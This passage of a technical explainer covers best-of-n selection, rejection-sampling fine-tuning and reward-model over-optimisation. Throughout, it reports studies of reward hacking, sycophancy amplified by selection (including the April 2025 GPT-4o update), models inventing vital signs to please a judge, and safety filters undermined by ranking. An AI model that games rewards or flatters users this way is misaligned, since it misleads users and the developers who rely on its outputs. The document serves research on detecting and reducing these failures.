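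The benefit of the final DPO stage is less certain than it appears in the table. The 8B model sometimes gave its answer without properly ending its reasoning. When Aneesh and colleagues stopped accepting those answers, DPO added only 0.4 points after rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but skipping the earlier stage still lowered the score by 3.5 points. DPO also raised the share of correct answers that the model abandoned when told it was wrong, from 22% to 32%.

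### Stability and compute

In 2023 Meta described the choice between rejection sampling and PPO as one between breadth and depth. Rejection sampling generates many answers to each prompt, while PPO generates only one. However, PPO updates the policy after each step, so each new answer comes from the updated policy, whereas rejection sampling draws all of a round's answers from the policy as it was at the start of the round. Meta noted that repeated rounds make the difference smaller.

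PPO was slow for the 70B Llama 2 model. Each iteration took about 330 seconds, so the 200 to 400 iterations that Meta ran would take 18 to 37 hours. Meta's system initially generated answers about 20 times slower than it should have because of how Meta split the model across machines, and fixing this took extra engineering. With rejection sampling, a developer can generate all the answers first and then run ordinary fine-tuning.

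By 2024 Meta had moved from PPO to DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that more complex reinforcement learning algorithms "tend to be less stable and harder to scale". Meta had tried PPO again and found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. It didn't publish figures for this comparison.

DPO had its own stability problems. The special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a message appear in both the chosen and rejected answers, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at once. Meta saw answers that repeated themselves at the end or stopped abruptly, so it removed these tokens from the loss.

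DPO can lower the probability of both answers, as can the part of the BoNBoN loss that targets the gap. Suppose the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 5 nats and the rejected answer's by 25. With β at 0.1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the policy is about 150 times less likely to give the chosen answer. Meta therefore added the supervised loss on the chosen answer with a weight of 0.2, and Aneesh and colleagues used the same weight.

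Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is simpler than reinforcement learning, but it doesn't always use less compute. In Chaudhry's experiment, it took 7 GPU-hours to train on the mixed prompts, versus 27 for GRPO. On the easy prompts it took 21 GPU-hours, versus 16 for GRPO, because there were many more correct answers to train on. The figures for rejection-sampling fine-tuning exclude the time spent generating the answers and testing other settings.

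### Using the methods together

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning can prepare a model for reinforcement learning. GRPO with a verifier needs groups that contain both right and wrong answers, and a model that almost never succeeds rarely produces such groups. Fine-tuning the model on its few correct answers can make correct answers common enough for GRPO to work. Meta also used rejection-sampling fine-tuning on Llama 2 before running PPO.

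Too much fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can hurt the final result if it leaves the policy with little variety to explore. *TailSFT* (2026) addresses this in ordinary supervised fine-tuning by filtering out examples the model already fits well, which improved results after reinforcement learning. Although the method isn't rejection sampling, it suggests that developers should choose fine-tuning data by how well the model performs after reinforcement learning, not just after fine-tuning.

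Rejection-sampling fine-tuning can also follow reinforcement learning, using selected outputs from the resulting model as a new dataset. Tencent did this for *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*. Starting from the model trained on that dataset, it then used GRPO to train two specialists, one for tasks such as pointing and measuring distances and one for tasks such as planning, and merged their parameters.

The collected data can also be used to combine several specialist models into one. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation system whose developers trained a separate GRPO model for each kind of content, then fine-tuned a single model on selected answers from all of them. This didn't always make the top recommendation more accurate, and on some tasks made it slightly less accurate. GRPO had concentrated each specialist on a few high-confidence items, so training on a broader mixture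 may have reduced precision at the top of the list.

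## What happens when the reward model is wrong?

A reward model's score is an estimate of true quality, so the highest-scoring candidate is probably a good answer but also probably one that the model has overrated. Its true quality is lower on average than its score, even if the reward model has no bias towards any kind of answer.

### How much of the gain is error?

Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 30 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring candidate scores about 2.9 points above average. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of that lead, about 1.4 points, is true quality and the other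 half is error.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent normal errors:

expected quality = score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

The table applies it to the example, where the fraction is one half.

| n | Winner's gain in score | Winner's gain in true quality | Gain with a perfect score |
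|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

This reward model would pick the better of two random candidates 75% of the time. If it did so only 65% of the time, its error would have about four times the variance of the candidates' quality. The highest-scoring of 30 candidates would then score 4.6 points above the average candidate but be only 0.9 points better in quality.

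With errors of this kind, true quality keeps rising as the number of candidates, n, increases, but by less than the score does. True quality can stop rising or fall only if the errors behave differently.

### Errors that cancel or reverse the gain

An error distribution has a heavy tail if extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed error, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the original model. But with light-tailed error, loosening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true quality.

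The difference is in what most likely produces a very high score. If quality and error are both normal, as in the example above, a score of 10 most likely consists of 5 points of quality and 5 of error, because two deviations of 5 are far more probable than one of 10. Suppose instead that quality is still normal but the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for any x above 1. An average answer with an error of 10 is then about 30,000 times as likely as an answer with 5 points of each, so the top-scoring answers are the ones with the largest errors, and their scores are almost no guide to their quality.

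The proof covers policies trained with a KL penalty, but the same reasoning applies to best-of-n once n is large enough. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of real reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. Their result therefore shows how a future reward model could fail, but doesn't explain the failures seen so far.

Selection lowers answer quality if the reward model overrates bad answers strongly enough. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.6 with quality. The highest-scoring of 30 candidates then scores 3.3 points above average, but its true quality is 0.25 points below average. A developer would probably catch this in an ordinary accuracy test, since the reward model would pick the better of two random candidates only 46% of the time.

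A reward model's errors are harder to detect when it is accurate on most answers but erratic on one rare, bad kind. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) gives a toy example. After a filter has removed 60% of the candidates, 97.5% of the rest have a true quality of 0.8 and 2.5% have a true quality of 0.2. The reward model's error averages zero for both kinds, but its standard deviation is 0.2 for the good answers and 1.0 for the bad ones.

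Average quality falls from 0.79 with one candidate to 0.20 with 8,192. A bad answer would win only about 5% of the time with 30 candidates, but wins 99.96% of the time with 8,192. The errors are normally distributed and unbiased, but the bad answers' scores vary more, so the highest score in a large batch almost always belongs to one of them.

### The over-optimisation curve

Gao and his co-authors, then at OpenAI, measured how far real reward models depart from the simple case. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers with a proxy and checked them with the gold model.

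As n increased, the gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, this curve fitted the gold score's gain:

gain = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, calculated from n with the formula given earlier. The coefficient α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the losses grow. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and falls back to zero at d = α/β. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the shape of the curve.

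| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 2.43 | 1.56 | 0.95 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is flat near its peak. In this example, a developer who stops at 30 candidates gets 95% of the largest possible gain with a fifth of the samples.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. This makes it more convincing than a curve fitted to all the data afterwards. They also found that:

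- Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation.
- A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help, but collecting four times as many did.
- A larger policy gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Independent normal error can't produce a falling curve. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, where patterns from its training data no longer hold.

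The gold score followed a similar curve, d(α − β log d), for policies trained with PPO. PPO moved much further from the original policy for the same gain, so one KL limit can't suit both methods. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score, although PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

The main weakness of the experiment is the gold model. It is itself a language model trained on human comparisons, and it may share errors with the proxies. It also can't show what happens when labelers are mistaken about what they want.

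### What later work confirmed and revised

Later experiments found the same rise and fall on questions with known correct answers. In *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), three small models generated up to 1,024 candidate answers to each mathematics or multiple-choice question, and four reward models chose among them. As n grew, accuracy typically rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. A program checked the answers, so the decline can't be a quirk of a gold model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that research on DPO has found a similar curve, so over-optimisation can happen even without a separate reward model.

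Aouad and his co-authors also filled a gap in the 2022 results, which gave no clear rule for how the amount of human data affects the curve. In their theory, the largest possible gain in true quality grows in proportion to

√(min(KL divergence, log M))

where M is the number of comparisons. The reason for the logarithm is that M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers. A policy can't do better than pick the best answer it has information about, and the best of 2M normal draws grows only as the square root of log M. With M = 3,000, √(log M) is 2.8, and with M = 300,000 it is 3.6, so a hundred times the data raises it by about a quarter.

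They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. The formula accounted for 97–99% of the variation in this peak. With noisy labels, about a third of which disagreed with the gold model's ranking, it accounted for 95–96%.

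The evidence for slow growth is strong, but its exact form is less certain. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M without the square root fitted about as well. The experiment drew all its comparisons from one fixed policy's answers, so it doesn't show that new comparisons add so little when a developer collects them from each new policy, as Meta did for Llama 2. Like the 2022 study, it had no human judges, and Aouad and colleagues didn't train a policy on the selected answers.

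### Is best-of-n the best way to select?

Theorists disagree about whether an imperfect reward model calls for a more cautious method than best-of-n. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n can perform worse than necessary. In one case they construct, its loss grows at least in proportion to √n times the reward model's typical error. They propose a rule that limits how much more probable any answer can become, and show that no method can do better under their assumptions.

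In March 2026 Sriraman and Block reached a different verdict. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method, apart from a logarithmic factor. Block is an author of both papers, and the proofs don't contradict each other, because they start from different assumptions:

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | High average true reward | High win rate against the original policy |
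| Reward model's error | Average squared gap between score and true reward | How often it puts two typical answers in the wrong order |
| Distance to a better policy | Chi-squared divergence, which a few very large probability ratios can dominate | How much of the better policy requires raising an answer's probability more than M times |

The effect of a wrong reward model depends most on whether the goal is a high win rate or a high average reward. Suppose that selection yields an answer slightly better than the original policy's 95% of the time and a dangerous one 5% of the time. If a better answer scores 1 and a dangerous one scores −100, the win rate is 95% but the average reward is about −4. The constructed examples that make best-of-n look bad rely on rare answers with very different true rewards, and such answers hardly affect the win rate.

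Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is the more natural goal because people only compare answers. The size of a "true reward" may not mean anything, and multiplying a reward model's scores by ten changes its squared error but not how it ranks answers. This argument is good for conversation and creative writing but much weaker for medical or safety questions, where developers care how bad the worst answers are. When an answer is either right or wrong, the two goals are the same, and both papers find that best-of-n is optimal if n is well chosen.

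The guarantee also requires a very accurate reward model. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as probable, so it can make the reward model's mistakes up to n times as common. If the reward model misorders one in 1,000 typical pairs, the win rate at n = 30 can be off by up to 3 percentage points. If it misorders one in four, the limit reaches 100 points at n = 4 and guarantees nothing. Best-of-n may still work well with such a reward model, as in the normal example, but this theorem doesn't explain why.

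Sriraman and Block also offer a variant that picks at random from the top 1/M of the candidates. With 300 candidates and M = 30, it picks one of the top ten. No answer becomes much more than M times as probable as it was before selection, so drawing more candidates doesn't make the result worse. In this sense the variant removes reward hacking, but errors can still become M times as common, and the developer has to tune M instead of the number of candidates. For fine-tuning, a developer could train on all ten top answers, which might also preserve some variety.

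### Remedies at answer time

The simplest remedy is to keep n moderate. In many experiments with up to about 100 candidates, including the tests of *West-of-N* with up to 64, true quality hasn't started to fall. However, the right n depends on the reward model. A developer can find it by having people, or a judge unrelated to the reward model, compare the winners at several values of n.

Averaging several reward models reduces error only to the extent that their mistakes differ. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, derive the accuracy of m equally good models on questions with two possible answers:

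accuracy = Φ(√(m / (s²(1 + η(m − 1)))))

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, s is the size of one model's noise relative to its signal, and η is the correlation between the models. The table assumes that each model is right 75% of the time.

| Correlation between models | One model | Five models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 93% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 81% | 83% |

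If the reward models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five models provide most of the benefit that any number could. Reward models trained on the same comparisons, or built from the same starting model, probably have correlated errors. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino suggest using a small set of answers whose true quality is known to choose each model's weight, and allow a negative weight for a model that tends to score worse answers higher.

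A pessimistic reward model gives lower scores to answers it has little evidence about. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) trains one with a method called PET. PET starts with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly uses it to pick the best of n samples. It then adjusts the model to lower the winners' scores relative to typical answers, while still requiring it to predict the human comparisons. A winner with good support in the comparisons keeps its high score because lowering it would make those predictions worse.

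They tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts written by a model with 1 billion parameters. The table shows how often an LLM judge preferred the selected summary to a human-written one. (The paper's caption for these figures names IMDB, a set of film reviews, but its text and other results show that they are for the summaries.)

| Reward model | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
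| Ordinary | 28.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.2% |
| PET | 38.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 36.8% |

Without selection, the rate was 25.6%. PET did better with 16 samples than the ordinary reward model did with 128. Its lead shrank from 9.8 points to 2.6 because the ordinary model kept improving with more samples and PET didn't. The ordinary model shows no sign of over-optimisation at these sample counts, so PET seems to have helped here by making the scores more accurate rather than by preventing over-optimisation.

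A developer can also keep the reward model and select less aggressively. Soft best-of-n chooses a candidate with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the candidate's score and a smaller λ means stronger selection. The rule from Huang and colleagues makes the probability roughly proportional to the score itself. If two candidates score 1.0 and 0.5 and λ is 0.1, soft best-of-n picks the first 148 times as often as the second, while a proportional rule picks it only twice as often.

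Hsu and colleagues' method, Best-of-Tails, moves between these two rules according to each prompt's scores. It selects cautiously when many candidates score close to the maximum and more aggressively when high scores are rare. (They call the first case a heavy tail, which is different from the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues study.) In Hsu and colleagues' tests, the cautious rule stopped improving early and best-of-n eventually got worse. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than the cautious rule and did not get worse later.

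This advantage may not apply when building fine-tuning data. Hsu and colleagues warn that their estimate of the tail can be unreliable with fewer than 50 samples, and Meta typically drew 10 to 30 per prompt for Llama 3. Best-of-n is also least likely to have passed its peak with so few samples.

### A safety filter can make selection less safe

Developers often remove unsafe candidates with a learned filter and then use the reward model to choose among the rest. In August 2026, Wachi and his co-authors showed that this second step can partly reverse the filter's effect. The filter misses a few unsafe answers, and if the reward model scores them highly, selection makes them more common.

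Suppose that 1% of candidates are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer. The top-scoring answer is then unsafe whenever at least one of these candidates appears, which happens 26% of the time with 30 candidates, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500. This can happen even if the filter's average error is tiny, because the result depends on how the reward model scores the unsafe answers that the filter misses.

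For a more realistic test, Wachi and colleagues drew 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful content. They filtered the answers with Llama Guard 3, ranked them with one of two reward models, and used a separate model, the HarmBench classifier, to decide which top-ranked answers were unsafe.

| Reward model | Unsafe winners, n = 1 | Unsafe winners, n = 256 |
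|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 9.1% | 6.8% |

The candidates, filter and safety labels were the same in both cases, so only the ranking can explain the difference. For 1.6% of the prompts at n = 256, all the answers that passed the filter were unsafe, whichever reward model ranked them. For the other prompts, an unsafe answer had to rank above at least one safe answer to be chosen. This happened 11.7% of the time with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork.

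Selecting more cautiously didn't always help. Wachi and colleagues tested a rule similar to Huang's. With Beaver, it kept the rate of unsafe answers closer to the starting level. With Skywork, it chose unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, more often than best-of-n, because it made less use of a ranking that favoured safe answers. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a second filter gave the same pattern with a smaller increase.

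A developer building fine-tuning data should therefore measure how many of the winning answers are unsafe. Testing the filter on ordinary candidates can make it look safer than it is. Running a second, different filter after selection could catch some of the unsafe answers the first one missed.

### When the policy trains on the selected answers

When a reward model selects among responses at answer time, each mistake affects one answer. Fine-tuning on the selected answers can spread a mistake to other prompts if it recurs in many of those answers, while unrelated mistakes should largely average out.

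Repeated rounds also increase the effective n, since six ideal rounds of best-of-10 are equivalent to a single round of best-of-1,000,000. With the invented coefficients used above, the gain would be close to its peak after two rounds (1.00), slightly lower after three (0.95) and much lower after six (0.38). Real policies imitate best-of-n imperfectly, so they may reach the peak sooner or later. A developer therefore has to check true quality after each round as well as choose a safe n at the start.

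Retraining the reward model between rounds should delay the fall in gold score. Gao and colleagues extended their PPO formula to k rounds with a new reward model in each, assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. The final gold score is then βd log k higher than after a single run covering the same total distance d. In this calculation, retraining reduces only the losses from moving away from the reward model's training data, and the ordinary random error remains.

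A policy trained with PPO can get much worse without a KL penalty. Xu, Kang and colleagues trained policies on Reddit summaries with and without one. The table shows the policies' win rates against human-written summaries, with the KL divergence from the starting policy in brackets.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2 nats) | 7.2% (192.6 nats) |
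| PET | 36.0% (11.6 nats) | 40.8% (114.0 nats) |

PET prevented the collapse, and its policy did well despite moving far from the original. But the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty did almost as well, so on this task PET replaced the penalty without clearly improving the result. On film reviews, where the aim was a positive tone, PET without a penalty scored 98.3% and the ordinary model with a penalty scored 91.8%.

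In the 2022 experiment, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like stopping training early and gave no better gold score at a given KL divergence. The same effect would also explain why the penalty helped here, so the two results may not conflict. The policy without a penalty had moved about 20 times as far, and stopping early helps a lot if the policy would otherwise go far past its peak.

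Another approach is to correct the reward model before training on it. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which answers experts should label for this purpose. Random samples from the current policy rarely include the unusual answers that the reward model badly overrates, yet these are the answers that training will make common. Their method, envelope sampling, works as follows:

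1. Optimise a copy of the policy against the uncorrected reward model or LLM judge.
2. Draw answers from this copy, accepting less probable answers more often than common ones.
3. Have experts label the accepted answers.
4. Correct the judge with these labels.
5. Train the original policy against the corrected judge.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and an LLM judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge gave credit for recorded vital signs, such as blood pressure, even when the model had invented them. Dandapanthula and colleagues took eight labelled notes, had another LLM rewrite the judge's instructions to match the labels, and trained the policy with DPO.

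| Policy | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling ordinary samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but the quality score hardly rose above its starting point. GPT-5.6 Terra labelled the notes and judged the results in place of physicians, so doctors might disagree with the scores. The result is an average over three training runs, and the 95% interval for the difference in quality between the two trained policies is 0.049 to 0.150.

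A second test shows why it matters which samples are labelled. A model answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreeing with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimisation and 37.7% after. With 256 labels on ordinary samples, the error rate was still above 33%, because almost all the labels went to correct answers. With 256 labels on envelope samples, it fell to 2.1%. Labelling every possible answer at least once took about 450 envelope samples, compared with more than 14,000 ordinary ones. Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated the effect of optimisation exactly for two possible answers per question, without training a model, so the figures isolate the effect of the sampling.

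The theory behind the method assumes that the judge's scores are already fairly close to the truth, which a developer usually can't verify. It also describes an idealised form of reinforcement learning or DPO. None of these experiments fine-tuned a policy on best-of-n winners, so how much PET or envelope sampling would help there is still unknown. But a developer can use the same idea in a small test before fine-tuning, by drawing a few hundred candidates for each of a few prompts and having people check the highest-scoring ones. Those candidates are more likely to reveal mistakes that are rare in ordinary samples but that several rounds of selection would amplify.

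## Which unwanted traits can the selected data teach?

Fine-tuning on selected answers can teach the policy any trait that many of those answers share, even if the trait doesn't make them better. A reward model may give higher scores to long or flattering answers because the people whose comparisons trained it preferred them. A trait can also come from the policy itself and remain in the selected data if the filter checks only whether the final answer is right.

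### Length, lists and confident wording

Lambert warns that when people compare answers, the opening words can sway them more than they should, and that many annotators favour long or neatly formatted answers. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong, is harder to detect and correct than length or formatting, and instructions to annotators often don't mention it.

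Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how often reward models' preferences differ from people's on such features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had an LLM rewrite answers to add one feature, such as a list or needless jargon, and then rewrite them again without it, so that both versions were rewrites. For each of five features, three people compared the two versions of 100 answers. The preferences of four reward models differed from those of the human majority 39.4% of the time on average.

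The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people mostly preferred lists too, so the models and people disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed more than half the time on vague answers and jargon, which is worse than chance.

All four reward models were trained on the same public data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from it, annotators chose an answer with a list over one without 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon over one without 54.4% of the time. A reward model can apparently turn a mild tendency into a strong one, perhaps because a list is easier to detect than a good argument. Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training pairs in which the version with the unwanted feature was rejected. This lowered the disagreement only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

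Developers have since corrected for length, sometimes too much. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested one older reward model and four recent ones on school mathematics. It compared a wrong solution with a correct one, in both a concise and a padded version. The older model chose the correct solution more often when it was padded. Several of the recent models chose it less often when it was padded, and sometimes scored a concise wrong solution above a long correct one.

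All five models favoured confident wording. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. They also scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. A policy fine-tuned on the selected answers could therefore learn to sound certain when it is guessing.

Scores also varied with how closely an answer matched a particular language model's style. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but for some models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative. When a developer selects among candidates from several models, the reward model may therefore favor a familiar style over a better answer.

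Some of these biases are easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues compared a reward model's internal activations on, for example, long and short answers, and removed the average difference before the final scoring step. When they picked the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, the correction cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.076 to 0.007. Accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so the bias had little effect on accuracy in this test. *BiasReducer* (2026) also changes only the final scoring layer, and can adapt the correction to new data without labels showing which answers people prefer.

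### Agreement with the user

Removing an average difference didn't work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a user's suggestion to the prompt. The table shows how often the reward model favoured the suggested answer. A perfect reward model would have 0% in the first column and 100% in the second.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
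|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-0.6B) | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI (Llama-3.1-8B) | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (older model) | 63% | 60% |

The Llama-based Skywork model led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time, so a high benchmark score doesn't rule out this bias. When Fein and colleagues reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, they also reduced agreement with correct ones or made something else worse.

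*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces sycophancy to comparisons between an answer that agrees with a user's mistake and one that corrects it. If the Bradley-Terry model fits people's choices, agreeing answers get a higher average score than corrective ones exactly when the average log-odds of people choosing them over corrective ones is above zero.

This average can differ from what people usually choose. Suppose people choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is unusually clear. The log-odds of choosing agreement are 0.41 and −4.60, and their weighted average is −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections higher on average. A few excellent corrections in the comparison data can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

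Annotators may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that shared mistakes do more damage when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as Llama 2's annotators did. Lambert raises the same question, but notes that using a separate judge is impractical for long conversations, which have to continue in real time.

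### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a preference signal that probably favoured agreement. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The problem arose in reinforcement learning, not rejection-sampling fine-tuning. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour more agreeable answers. It had also made other changes, including to how the model used memory and feedback. Each change had looked useful alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI made this assessment afterwards, without an experiment to separate the causes.

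The usual tests missed the model's sycophancy. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the new version because of the users' reactions. A trial that measures what users like is poorly suited to detecting flattery. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests and let behavioural problems block a launch, even when the user data looked good.

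Rejection sampling with a reward model trained on the same ratings would tend to select the more agreeable candidates, although the effect would probably be weaker than in reinforcement learning.

### When selection amplifies a trait

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give a condition for when selection makes a trait more common. Both work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Suppose a developer groups the candidates for one prompt by score and measures how many in each group have the trait:

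- If the share rises with the score, keeping the best of n makes the trait more common, and a larger n strengthens the effect.
- If the share falls as the score rises, selection makes the trait rarer.
- If the share is the same at every score, selection doesn't change it.

As n increases, winners have higher scores, so the trait's frequency among winners moves towards its frequency among responses with those scores.

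For example, a user writes, "The Moon has phases because the Earth's shadow covers it, right?" The policy agrees in 30% of its answers. We divide the answers into three equal groups by score and assume that within each group, agreement is unrelated to the score. With n = 4, the winner comes from the top group unless all four candidates fall below it, so the probability of a top-group winner is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80%. The table shows how many winners agree with the user under four possible reward models.

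| Share agreeing at low, middle and high scores | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 50% | 30% | 39% | 46% | 50% |
| 30%, 30%, 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 50%, 30%, 10% | 30% | 21% | 14% | 10% |
| 5%, 65%, 20% | 30% | 33% | 28% | 21% |

In the last row the share first rises with the score and then falls, so the condition doesn't apply. Selection makes agreement slightly more common at n = 2 but rarer at n = 10. Shapira and colleagues give a formula that covers such cases too:

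change in the trait's frequency = n × Cov(trait, Fⁿ⁻¹)

Here the trait is 1 if an answer has it and 0 if not. F is the answer's rank among the policy's answers, as before, and Cov is the covariance over those answers. As n grows, Fⁿ⁻¹ becomes tiny for all but the top-ranked answers. A reward model that gives agreeing answers lower scores on average can therefore still amplify agreement if a few agreeing answers get the highest scores.

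Shapira and colleagues tested whether selection makes agreement with users' mistakes more or less common, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30–40% of the prompts. They then applied best-of-n to ordinary samples. As n grew, the selected answers agreed with the user's mistake more often on those prompts and less often on the others. The overall effect on a fine-tuning dataset therefore depends on which kind of prompt is more common in it.

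One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false claim. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops reinforcement learning from increasing sycophancy, but they didn't test it. A developer would also need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a user only hints at a belief.

### A test on 108 deliberately flawed models

Africa and Mani also tested what happens when models with a known flaw train on their own answers. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to produce 108 models, each with one of four flaws: sycophancy, reward hacking, reliance on a misleading cue, or emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly in general.

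About 20 examples were enough to make the models sycophantic. In each example, a user gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant confirmed it, but the models learned to confirm wrong answers too.

Africa and Mani then applied seven methods for making a model's answers more consistent, most of which fine-tune the model on answers it has selected or revised itself. Sycophancy fell in only 25% of the runs, while reward hacking fell in 63% and emergent misalignment in 72%.

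In an appendix, Africa and Mani tested rejection-sampling fine-tuning with an external reward model, the Llama-based Skywork model from the table above. The reward model scored several of the flawed model's answers to each prompt, and they trained the flawed model on the highest-scoring ones. As a control, they trained the same kinds of model on one unselected answer per prompt. Each result comes from 20 runs, five for each of four starting models.

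| Flaw | Runs with a decrease, reward-model selection | Average change in points | Runs with a decrease, no selection | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2 of 20 | +1.5 | 6 of 20 | −0.7 |
| Reward hacking | 13 of 20 | −6.2 | 14 of 20 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 15 of 20 | −0.5 | 16 of 20 | −0.8 |
| Misleading cue | 8 of 20 | +1.7 | 8 of 20 | +1.2 |

With reward-model selection, sycophancy rose in 18 of 20 runs. That is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004), although the average rise was small. Reward hacking fell in 13 of 20 runs, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.26).

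Reward hacking fell at least as much without selection, so these results don't show that the reward model caused the fall. Africa and Mani conclude that training on model-written answers, even unselected ones, explains much of the change in the flawed models' behaviour. Developers need a random-selection control for the same reason when they measure improvements in quality.

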